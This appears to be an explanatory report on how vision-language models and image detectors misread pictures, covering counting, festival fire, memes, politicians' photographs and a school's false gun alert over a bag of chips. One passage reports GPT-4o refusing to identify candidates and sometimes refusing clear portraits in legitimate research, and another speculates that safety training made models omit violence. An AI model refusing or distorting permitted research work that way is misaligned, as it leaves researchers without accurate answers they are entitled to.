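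The models could have scored perfectly on the original pictures without counting, because a model could answer "three" for the stripes in the Adidas logo from memory. One of the seven tasks suggests that counting itself was part of the problem. The researchers invented the grids of dots or tally marks for this task, so the models could not have memorized the answers. But the models gave the right number for the one cell that broke the pattern only 22.4% of the time, and often gave the number that the surrounding cells suggested.

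Removing the background more than doubled average accuracy and cut the share of answers giving the familiar number to 35.1%. This fits the idea that a shoe around the stripes prompts the model to answer from what it learned about Adidas. But at least a quarter of the answers without the background were neither right nor the familiar number, so the models still often miscounted.

Other evidence suggests that the visual information was available. A simple classifier trained on the output of image encoders identified the right number of legs in 95.3% of cases, while the complete models got about 2% of the animal pictures right. The information seems to have been lost or overridden before the models answered. Gideoni and colleagues found a possible reason when they trained 37 versions of LLaVA with different image encoders. Versions whose image vectors were arranged more like the language model's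 tended to do better on Vo and colleagues' test. This relationship almost disappeared on two reasoning tests, so it can't be explained simply by some encoders being better at everything. The researchers have not shown that correcting the arrangement would reduce the errors.

Giving the familiar answer is often sensible. Suppose that one Adidas-style logo in 1,000 has four stripes, and that the visual evidence in a picture is 100 times as likely with four stripes as with three. The probability of four stripes is then:

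(0.001 × 100) / (0.001 × 100 + 0.999 × 1) = 9%

Answering "three" would usually be right for such pictures on the web, but Vo and colleagues' altered pictures were all exceptions. Even so, four clearly visible stripes are much stronger evidence than 100 to 1, and a careful observer would trust them. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the test, making far fewer mistakes than the models.

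Asking the models to check their answers or rely only on the image helped only slightly. Showing them examples of altered objects with the correct answers did not help, and some models generated text questioning whether the examples were valid. In a separate analysis, o3 skipped its reasoning step on 36.1% of the questions. Two models with special training in counting averaged 36.0%, so training can reduce the problem.

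Vo and colleagues report similar behavior in GPT-5 and Grok-4, both from 2025. None of the studies described here tested newer leading commercial models, so it is unclear how often the best models of late 2026 make such mistakes.

### Festivals and wildfires

Some symbols have several meanings, and only the setting shows which one applies. Yu, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures*, tested this with fire. They gave nine vision-language models 77 pictures of festivals and emergencies and asked each model to identify "the cultural event or tradition" shown. The table averages the published accuracy of the nine models:

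| Event | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Burning Man (United States) | 84% |
| Las Fallas (Spain) | 64% |
| Guy Fawkes Night (Britain) | 41% |
| Lewes Bonfire (England) | 31% |
| Inti Raymi (Peru) | 21% |
| Sadeh (Iran) | 2% |
| Samhuinn (Scotland) | 2% |
| Huobajie (China) | 0% |
| Wildfires and other emergencies | 89% |

Yu and colleagues interpret the results as a bias towards Western culture. Fame may be a better explanation, since the models did much worse on Scotland's Samhuinn than on Peru's Inti Raymi. That would match the effect of frequency on CLIP, although the researchers did not count how often captions mention each festival. Some percentages are based on very few pictures. Every score for Guy Fawkes Night is a multiple of one-third, which suggests that it had only three pictures. The paper also shows GPT-4o correctly identifying Huobajie in an example, but its accuracy tables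 give the model 0% for that festival.

The label "bonfire festival" for Huobajie describes roughly what is happening but misses the specific tradition. Qwen2.5-VL made a different mistake when it labeled a wildfire "Guy Fawkes Night", because it applied a festival meaning of fire in the wrong setting. The nine models gave about ten wrong answers to 90 questions about emergencies, and several of those answers named a festival.

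The question encouraged the models to mistake a wildfire for a festival, because it assumed that every picture showed a cultural event. Yu and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, as a stress test. They did not try a neutral question such as "What is shown in this image?", so we can't tell from their results how often the models would make this mistake without the prompting.

### A dagger in a mother's hand

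A painting can include a detail that reverses the meaning of a familiar scene. In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models*, Padó and Thomas (2025) showed three small open models 38 pictures of artworks and asked eight questions about each, including whether it used a symbol to express emotion. Padó, a computational linguist, and Thomas, an art historian, judged the answers themselves and did not calculate accuracy scores.

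The models often recognized conventional symbols, such as a skull for mortality or a book for wisdom. They had more trouble with Delacroix's painting of Medea, who murders her children in Greek myth. In the painting, she holds them close with a dagger in her hand. The largest of the three models overlooked the dagger and described "a tender and intimate moment". A smaller one mentioned a blade but still interpreted the picture as a symbol of motherly love.

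Padó and Thomas suggest that safety training may have discouraged the models from describing violence, but the models made similar mistakes with other pictures. The models were also not given the paintings' titles, while a museum visitor who didn't recognize Medea could read her name on the wall.

Familiar combinations can also lead a model to report a symbol that isn't there. In Dürer's engraving of Melancholy, a winged woman sits among tools and instruments. One model called her an angel and described a halo that the engraving doesn't show. Padó and Thomas think the resemblance to religious pictures may be the reason. The wording of the question probably contributed too. When asked whether a work used a symbol, the models nearly always answered yes, then described colors or facial expressions as symbols to support the answer.

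### Coded meanings in memes

Memes often combine words and pictures that are harmless separately but cruel together. Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave four models 500 memes from a public collection, half of them labeled hateful. The models found between 32% and 57% of the hateful ones. GPT-4o mini did best after seeing three examples, finding 57% of the hateful memes and correctly judging 74% of the others not hateful. Its overall accuracy was about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. All four models are small or date from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

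One meme mocks an immigrant family by putting the words "family trip in Mexico" with a distressing picture of them. Qwen2 identified a border patrol agent and people who were probably immigrants, read the words and suggested that they might be ironic, but it missed the mockery and classified the meme as non-hateful. Claude 3 Haiku took the words literally and described a family trip to Mexico.

LLaVA and Claude 3 Haiku also made the opposite mistake, labeling a harmless meme hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". Counting correct labels alone can also hide misreadings. GPT-4o mini correctly labeled a racist meme hateful, but its explanation cited a harmless phrase as the problem and ignored the one that made the meme racist.

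## Vision-language models applied to politicians' photographs

Political scientists now use vision-language models on the kind of photograph that misled the party classifier. They usually ask the model whether a photograph shows a flag, a suit or a particular politician, and then compare the parties themselves, rather than asking it to guess the party. These answers are easier to check because anyone can see whether a photograph shows a flag. Logos like the one on the red T-shirts are still a problem. The most detailed of these studies detected almost no organizations' symbols.

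### Finding flags, suits and podiums

In *Perceive, Refine, Reason* (2026), Weihong Qi and Chen Ling studied 103,920 images that 472 members of Congress posted on Facebook in the last five months of the 2024 election campaign. They looked for nine categories: U.S. flags, ties, suits, podiums, solo speakers, the military, and the symbols of official bodies, organizations and politicians. Their system has three stages:

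1. An open-vocabulary detector, which searches for whatever a written prompt names, draws a box around each possible match. The researchers set its threshold low so that it would miss as little as possible.
2. A program called Segment Anything traces the exact pixels of each object, which gives its size and position. Another step removes duplicates.
3. The vision-language model GPT-4.1 mini receives the picture with the remaining candidates numbered. It accepts, rejects or relabels each one and writes a reason.

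In one senator's photograph, the detector drew eight boxes, the second stage kept five, and the model accepted four. In another picture, the model rejected the label "US flag", giving the reason that the flag was the Dominican Republic's. It also relabeled a "suit" as military, citing the badges and ribbons. A reviewer who doesn't know the flags can check these reasons, although a sensible reason doesn't prove that the model relied on it.

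To measure accuracy, two trained coders marked 220 objects in 105 randomly chosen images and settled their disagreements by discussion. The system did well enough on three categories for the researchers to use them:

| Category | Objects marked | Detections that were correct | Objects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. flag | 39 | 78.6% | 84.6% |
| Podium | 14 | 80.0% | 57.1% |
| Suit | 106 | 93.5% | 40.6% |

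Across all nine categories, only 36.9% of the detector's own boxes were correct. The later stages raised this to 80.2%, but they also lowered the share of objects found from 50.1% to 33.2%. (The three rows above already add up to 84 objects, or 38% of the 220, so the overall figures must come from a different count.)

All four detectors the researchers tried found almost none of the symbols of organizations or politicians. The six rejected categories had only 61 marked objects in total, too few to measure these failures precisely. The prompts may partly explain the failures. The detector received only the category's name, and "organization symbol" doesn't describe any particular shape. "Habitat for Humanity logo" might work better, but researchers would have to know in advance which organizations to look for.

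The result also doesn't show whether GPT-4.1 mini can recognize the logos. The model evaluates only what the detector has boxed, so it isn't tested on logos that the detector misses.

### What the flags show about party

In Qi and Ling's main comparison, flags appeared in 41.6% of Republicans' images and 34.2% of Democrats'. The paper describes Republicans as 1.37 times as likely to display one, but 1.37 is the odds ratio:

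odds ratio = (0.416 / 0.584) / (0.342 / 0.658) = 1.37

ratio of the percentages = 0.416 / 0.342 = 1.22

The published percentages of Republicans' and Democrats' images containing flags can't refer to the whole collection. The system detected 29,178 flags, so at most 28% of the 103,920 images could contain one. The comparison covers 44,197 images, perhaps only those in which the system had detected something. If so, the shares among all images are roughly 19% for Republicans and 14% for Democrats, much lower than the published percentages.

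Qi and Ling also correct the flag counts for the system's mistakes:

corrected count = detections × P / R

P is the share of detections that are correct, so multiplying by it removes the expected false ones. R is the share of real cases that the system finds, so dividing by it adds back the missed ones. For images with flags, P / R is 1.11, and the researchers apply this factor to both parties. They argue that the detector has no information about party, so it should miss flags equally often in both parties' images.

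The system may detect Republicans' flags more often than Democrats' because they take up more of the image. Flags filled 4.9% of the image on average in Republicans' pictures and 3.9% in Democrats', and larger objects are generally easier to detect. To produce the whole party gap, the system would have to find about 93% of Republicans' flags and 76% of Democrats'. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the gap and could easily go unnoticed in a sample with 39 flags.

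Legislators with more conservative voting records also displayed flags more often. Qi and Ling conclude that flag display rises gradually with ideology rather than simply jumping between the parties. But they fitted one line to the House and another to the Senate, with both parties in each. A line like that can slope upward even if ideology makes no difference within either party. The same problem affected the party classifier, whose correlation with voting scores was much weaker within each party than overall. Separate lines for Democrats and Republicans would show whether flag display also rises with ideology within each party.

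### Two opposite results about suits

Republicans were slightly less likely than Democrats to appear in suits, with an odds ratio of 0.93. *Adapting Public Personas* (Qi, Dave and Ling, 2025), an earlier study of nearly the same images, compared legislators' websites with their posts on Facebook, X and TikTok. It found, however, that Republicans' Facebook images were more formal than Democrats'.

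The two studies measured formality differently. In the earlier one, the model LLaVA-1.5 wrote a one-sentence description of each image, and an image with people in it counted as formal if the description contained the word "suit". A description can leave out a visible suit. The model might also use "suit" for a man's jacket and "blazer" for a woman's, which could skew comparisons between the parties because they differ in their share of women. The system in the later study missed six suits in ten.

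The earlier study also found only weak evidence for a party difference. The formality result had a p-value of 0.054. Of nine image comparisons, only one had a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. It showed that Democrats posted more campaign images, with a p-value of 0.041. If there were no real differences, nine independent tests would still produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 37% of the time.

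Qi and colleagues used agreement between people as a benchmark for the models' labels, but only for text. Two of the authors independently labeled a sample of statements and posts with one of 11 topics and a political stance on a seven-point scale. The table compares how often they agreed with how often the models matched the human labels:

| Source | Topic: people agreed | Topic: model matched | Stance: people agreed | Stance: model matched |
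|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official websites | 64.7% | 64.2% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Facebook | 85.2% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| X | 75.3% | 78.7% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| TikTok | 71.3% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 63.1% |

The models' scores come close to the human figures and exceed them on X, but this doesn't show that the models are as accurate as people. The authors measured their own agreement first, then revised their labels together and compared the models with the revised labels. Either author's original labels would probably have matched the revised ones more often than they matched the other author's.

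One author labeled 200 pictures. The models matched 82.0% of the labels for the type of content, 89.0% for whether the picture showed a group, an individual or nobody, and 79.5% for formality. Without a second coder, we can't tell whether the 79.5% for formality reflects a poor tool or a question on which people would also disagree.

### Checking whether a politician is in the picture

When workers judged the politics of news photographs, they most often cited a person they recognized. Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026), in *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, tested whether GPT-4o could recognize leading candidates in Germany's 2021 election. They collected 1,424 Instagram stories, which disappear after a day, and 547 permanent posts from five parties and their leading candidates. They used only the first frame of each video.

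They compared a 2024 version of GPT-4o with FaceNet512, a network that matches faces against reference pictures, about 15 for each candidate. They also had GPT-4o and two other tools sort pictures of the candidates by the number of people in focus: none, one, two, or three or more. Thirteen people identified the candidates by hand. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.86 for stories and 0.94 for posts, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The models' macro F1 scores were:

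| Task | Model | Stories | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the candidate present? | GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| | FaceNet512 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| How many people? | GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| | Google Cloud Vision | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| | RetinaFace | 0.48 | 0.53 |

In stories, GPT-4o missed fewer of each candidate's appearances than FaceNet512 did (7% to 13%, compared with 37% to 50%). But it more often reported a candidate in pictures without one (15% of them, compared with 1%).

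The wording of the question may have contributed to these false reports by making the model more likely to answer yes. GPT-4o usually refuses to identify people in pictures, so the team gave it the candidate's name and party and asked whether the image showed that person. This made the task easier, but the model still occasionally refused to answer about clear portraits.

The counting scores partly measure whether a tool can follow a definition of whom to count. GPT-4o had instructions to count people in focus, while RetinaFace counted every face it detected, including those in the background and on posters.

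The study did not test whether GPT-4o recognized the candidates by reading their names, which may be printed on campaign pictures. Blurring the words and repeating the question would show how much the model had relied on them.

### Errors that each approach can expose

Mistakes are easier to diagnose when a system codes visible indicators, such as logos, than when it predicts party directly. If the system misses a logo on volunteers' shirts, a coder can compare the picture with the output and see what went wrong. When a party classifier gets the same picture wrong, its output doesn't show why.

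Indicator coding misses any clue that researchers didn't think to list. For example, a researcher who listed only flags, suits and podiums would have missed the Capitol building, which the party classifier apparently learned to use.

A single indicator also says little about one photograph. Suppose that a program answers "Republican" whenever it detects a flag and "Democrat" otherwise. With equal numbers of images from each party and the published flag rates, its accuracy would be:

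½ × 0.416 + ½ × (1 − 0.342) = 53.7%

The party classifier reached 59.3% on single photographs, though these came from a different Congress. Researchers could use this kind of gap to check their list of indicators by training one model on the indicators alone and another on the full images, then testing both on the same new photographs. If the second did much better, the images would contain clues missing from the list.

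A researcher can misinterpret a symbol even when the indicators are accurate. For example, a system could correctly report red shirts and a charity's logo, and the researcher could still wrongly treat the red as a sign of party affiliation.

### When raters disagree

Discussion is a sensible way to settle disagreements about whether a picture contains a flag, because it either does or doesn't. Sirotkina argues that averaging or majority voting is a mistake when the question calls for an evaluation. If Democrats and Republicans consistently evaluate a picture differently, that difference is a finding that a single score would hide.

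Suppose people rate two pictures from 1 to 7. Everyone gives the first a 4, while Democrats give the second a 6 and Republicans give it a 2. If half the raters are from each party, both pictures average 4. If 70% are Democrats and 30% are Republicans, the second picture's average rises to 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8, even though each party's ratings are the same as before.

The argument depends on whether group differences are repeatable. When Sirotkina compared random halves of her raters, the party gaps in the two halves correlated at 0.74, the age gaps at 0.27 and the gender gaps at 0.20. These figures understate the reliability of the full data because each half has only half the raters. A standard correction, 2r / (1 + r), raises them to 0.85, 0.43 and 0.33. Most of the variation in the party gap across images is therefore real, while most of the variation in the age and gender gaps is chance.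 Averaging Democrats' ratings with Republicans' loses information, but there is much less evidence that averaging men's with women's does.

She also trained a classifier to predict from an image whether two groups would rate it differently. It correctly classified at least 68.7% of the divisive images and of the agreed-upon images when the groups were the two parties, and at least 78.9% of each when they were liberals and conservatives. Its inputs included the image's policy topic, so it may have partly learned which topics divide people.

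These results concern how people feel about images rather than what they think the images mean. Two people can agree that a photograph shows soldiers guarding a border and disagree about whether they like it. Sirotkina's reanalysis of protest photographs comes closer to addressing meaning. Earlier raters had scored these pictures for violence, and the more violent ones tended to be those that her classifier predicted Republicans would rate more favorably than Democrats would (a correlation of 0.42). But nobody had recorded the earlier raters' politics, so, as she acknowledges, the data can't show whether Democrats and Republicans see different amounts of violence. They may see the same amount and feel differently about the picture.

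Researchers could test this directly by showing the same protest photographs to people whose party is known, and asking whether there is a fire, how violent the scene looks and how they feel about it. If repeated tests found that the parties differed on violence as well as on feelings, her argument would also apply to what people see in an image.

The question of which party a legislator belongs to has a correct answer, so a majority vote is a reasonable way to combine guesses. The individual votes are still worth publishing, because a vote of 26 to 24 suggests that the photograph contains little evidence of party, while a vote of 50 to 0 for the wrong party suggests a shared stereotype.

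### What a new party-guessing test would need

Nobody appears to have repeated the 2019 test by giving a vision-language model the photographs alone. The closest study, *GPT-4V(ision) as A Social Media Analysis Engine* (Lyu, Huang and colleagues, 2023), gave GPT-4V the images and text of 500 posts by members of Congress. The model classified the ideology of 60.4% of the posts correctly and relied mostly on the text.

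*SoMeLVLM* (Zhang, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a model for social media tasks, including answering questions about ideology. Of the model's valid answers to these questions, 73.2% were correct, but only about three-quarters of its answers were valid, so its overall accuracy was 55.1%. BLIP-2, a general model without this training, always gave a valid answer and scored 53.5%. The models used in both studies are now far out of date.

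Researchers could test a vision-language model on the 272 photographs from Xi and colleagues' comparison of people with the party classifier, without captions or account names. They would need to cover the account owner's face, because the model might recognize a politician even if its answer doesn't name them. They should also add photographs of newly elected members taken after the model's training ended, since the original pictures may be in its training data.

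The prompt should state that half the photographs come from each party, and the researchers should report refusals separately. They could then repeat the test with the words blurred to measure how much reading them improves accuracy. Shrinking the images to 224 pixels would show how much accuracy depends on detail that the old classifier probably never received.

With 272 photographs, the test could detect only a large improvement. If the old and new models made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 120 photographs. For the improvement to be significant by McNemar's test, the new model would then have to classify 22 more photographs correctly than the old one, an accuracy of about 72% compared with 63.6%. A larger set would be better, as long as it included more politicians as well as more pictures of the same ones.

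The researchers should also ask for a probability, because a count of right answers can penalize a model for understanding a picture. In the invented example of the red shirts, recognizing the Habitat logo should lower the probability of "Republican" from 69% to 50%. If the model then has to name a party, it can only guess. Cross-entropy loss would credit the model for the lower probability on the Democrat's photograph, where the loss is 0.69 for an answer of 50% and 1.17 for 69%.

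## A bag of chips reported as a gun at a Maryland school

On October 20, 2025, a gun-detection system at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of chips for a firearm. The students' lawyers allege that the system gave the probability of a gun as 90%, a figure that is useful only if the people reading it know what it refers to. School safety staff canceled the alert within two minutes, but armed police arrived 17 minutes later and detained the student who had been holding the bag.

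### What the software flagged

The system, Omnilert Gun Detect, searches footage from ordinary security cameras for objects that look like guns. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), a Newsweek article, describes how an alert reaches a school. The software estimates how likely each object is to be a weapon. If the estimate passes a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the images and decide whether to forward them.

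Taki Allen, who was 16, had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education later investigated the alert. Its report, as quoted by The Banner, attributes the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. He was holding an item that "extended slightly beyond the fingers" near his hip or pocket. Matthews adds that the object's reflective properties contributed. An Omnilert spokesperson also blamed how the bag was lit and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

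These explanations are compatible, since a small, shiny object held at the hip can look something like a pistol. But they do not establish which parts of the picture produced the score. Reading the brand name might not have helped, because the bag was crumpled, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The 90% figure comes from the lawsuit that Allen and three other students filed in November 2026 against Omnilert, the county and its school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, also alleges in *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026) that school officials knew the system regularly produced false alerts. Its summary of the complaint, *Omnilert*, alleges that the company's human reviewers missed the error. Omnilert has maintained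 that the system worked as designed because it detected a possible threat and sent it to people for review.

The school system's reviewers did catch the mistake. They were two school safety officials and a facilitator from the county police, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). The update does not give their reasons for canceling the alert. They only had to see that there was no gun, not recognize a bag of chips. They may have noticed the object's shape, or known that players waiting for a ride often have snacks, which would explain the object in Allen's hand much as the charity explained the red T-shirts.

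Omnilert's monitors presumably knew about snacks too, so that knowledge was not enough to prevent the mistake. They may also have needed less evidence to forward an image than the school's reviewers needed to call the police.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather believes that racial bias contributed. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software analyzes objects and not a person's race. That is weaker evidence than a comparison of error rates. A detector that has no information about race could still produce more false alerts for some students, for instance if it is worse at distinguishing an object from a dark-skinned hand in poor light. Investigators could test for this by photographing people with different skin tones holding the same harmless objects under the same lights.

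### Why the police came after the cancellation

The school system's timeline shows an 11-minute gap between the cancellation and the principal's report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | The three reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
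| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

School administrators receive Omnilert's notifications for awareness only, and the central safety office decides whether to call the police. The principal was therefore not supposed to decide whether the object was a gun. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector general found that zooming in on the image on a phone could make someone miss the separate text announcing a cancellation. The principal told investigators that the text went unnoticed until after the police had cleared the school grounds. A screenshot does not update when somebody cancels an alert, and the students allege that the principal sent the school's police officer one of the original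 alert without checking whether the alert was still active.

The first officer came in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", according to Baltimore County Public Schools. That description presented the software's guess as fact and left out its source. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts the complaint's version of what followed. Eight officers arrived, several with guns drawn, and handcuffed and searched all four students. The officers had not seen the cancellation. One of them commented, "It's the Omnilert," after the search.

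A more accurate detector would have prevented this incident, but so would a cancellation that reached everyone who had received the alert. Failing to pass on the cancellation would have been just as dangerous if the software had mistaken a phone or an umbrella for a gun. The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. Investigators received no attendance logs, so they could not confirm the training that administrators had supposedly been given before the system went live.

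The students' lawyers suggest that the police dispatch system should record cancellations automatically and that dispatchers should check an alert's status before sending officers. These changes seem a stronger safeguard than more training because they would still work if a principal missed a text. Training would still be necessary for alerts that nobody had canceled.

### Many false alerts and very few guns

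False alerts are routine in Baltimore County. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, according to Matthews's account of the inspector general's report. Of the alerts that reached the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If these rates apply to the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools, and fewer than four required a call to the police.

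The lawsuit claims that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives, citing the inspector general's report. This overstates the report's finding, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Detecting a police officer's holstered pistol would also be correct, even though it would not require a call to the police.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when guns are very rare. Suppose that, over a year:

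- The cameras record 100 million separate scenes of a person holding something. With 9,500 cameras, the inspector general's count, and 180 school days, that is about 58 scenes per camera per day.
- Ten of these scenes show a gun.
- The software flags 90% of the scenes with a gun.
- It wrongly flags one in every 100,000 scenes without a gun.

The software then gives the right answer for 99.999% of the harmless scenes, but the remainder still amounts to about 1,000 false alerts. There are nine correct ones, so the chance that an alert shows a gun is:

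9 / (9 + 1,000) = 0.9%

The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is how often guns appear in the scenes that the detector examines. With the same detector, the numbers would be:

| Scenes with a gun, out of 100 million | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 47% |
| 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.09% |

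Human review can improve these odds. If Omnilert's monitors discarded 96% of the false alerts in the third row and kept every correct one, 40 false alerts and nine correct ones would remain, so 18% of the remaining alerts would show a gun. The county's figure was below 1% even after human review. Dangerous guns may be rarer in its schools than in the example, or the software may flag harmless objects more often.

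Omnilert could raise the threshold for an alert, but the software would then miss more guns. In January 2025, it failed to detect the gun that a student used to kill another student at Antioch High School in Nashville. Gizmodo's *School’s AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting* reported that district officials blamed the camera positions. If no camera had a clear view of the gun, a lower threshold would not have helped.

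A school could reasonably accept hundreds of false alerts for early warning of one shooting, if each one takes only a minute of somebody's time. That was not the case at Kenwood. The Banner reports that the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. If the school system received 3,000 false alerts and lost track of one cancellation in 1,000, the police would get about three needless calls.

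### What a score of 90% means

A detector's score is a number that a network computes from part of an image. Functions such as the logistic keep it between 0 and 1, but they do not ensure that it matches how often the detector is right. For example, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a score of 95.5% for a picture of a meerkat with that word written over it.

A score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 of every 100 objects with a score of 90% are guns. The county's figures give reason to doubt that the scores are calibrated, since fewer than 1% of forwarded alerts needed the police. The figures are not conclusive, because most of those alerts could have had lower scores, and detecting a gun is still correct when no police response is needed.

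A score can also be calibrated on the training images but badly wrong in a school. Suppose that half the training images show a gun, and that 90% of those with a score of 90% do. Such a score then multiplies the odds of a gun by nine, from 1 to 1 up to 9 to 1. In the school example, the odds before anyone looks at the score are only about 1 to 10 million. The same evidence raises them to:

9 × (1 / 10,000,000) = about 1 in 1.1 million

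In the earlier example, the software flags 90% of guns and only 0.001% of other objects, so an alert multiplies the odds of a gun by 90,000. The chance of a gun is still below 1%, so a detector must provide much stronger evidence than this to be useful in a school.

Engineers can correct for the difference if they know roughly how often guns appear where the detector will operate. Omnilert has not made public how it trains its software or adjusts its scores, so the 90% could include such a correction. If it does not, the number mostly measures how closely an object resembles the guns in the training images. The press release describes the 90% as the probability of a gun "being on campus", which a score for one object cannot measure.

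A principal would learn more from the record of earlier alerts, such as "four of the last 1,000 alerts with a similar score showed a real gun." That figure would reflect the base rate, and the school system could check it against its own files.

### Objects in familiar and unfamiliar surroundings

The inspector general's explanation suggests that the hand around the bag affected the result. Researchers have measured how much surroundings can affect recognition, though not with Omnilert's software.

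In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained a network to identify animals in photographs from camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. They then tested it on new photographs from the training locations and from other locations. It got about 19% of the photographs wrong at familiar locations and 41% at unfamiliar ones. When they cropped the photographs to the animals, the error rates fell to about 8% and 20%.

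Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the errors, so the background was part of the problem. But the network still made more than twice as many errors at new locations as at familiar ones, and cropping does not change the lighting, the camera angle or the animal's distance from the camera. School cameras are also fixed, and the Kenwood alert came after sunset. If the software had been trained on few night scenes from similar cameras, a shiny bag under outdoor lights might have been unusually hard for it to identify.

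People depend on surroundings too. In *Putting Visual Object Recognition in Context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2020) asked people to name objects in photographs while changing one property of the surroundings at a time. Normal surroundings made objects easier to recognize, especially small ones, and a moderately blurred background still helped. Objects pasted into the wrong kind of scene were harder to recognize. The team also built a network that processes an object and its surroundings separately before combining them, and its results came close to people's across the experiments.

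Pasting an object into another photograph can leave visible edges or mismatched light. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) avoided this by generating household scenes in a 3D simulator. They could make an object float, put it in an unlikely place or change its size without altering the rest of the room. Both people and models did worse when the object didn't fit its surroundings. A network designed to combine information about the object and the scene did better than the standard models and was about as accurate as people.

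These results make it plausible that a hand near a hip could raise a detector's score for a gun. Pictures of armed people usually include a hand around the weapon, so a network could learn to treat the hand as a sign of a gun, as ImageNet networks learned to associate bird feeders with hummingbirds. But the experiments cannot show that this happened at Kenwood. They measured how well people and models named an object that was always present, while Omnilert's software had to report nothing in nearly every scene. Chips are also ordinary outside a school, so the bag was not out of context, and a person who relied on the setting would have been less likely to suspect a gun.

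Someone with access to the software could test the explanation by editing the original video to remove the bag from Allen's hand, move the hand away from his hip or make the bag less shiny, separately and in combination. If an empty hand at the hip still scored about 90%, the software was responding mainly to the hand. If each change alone made the score fall sharply, the alert depended on all three features together.
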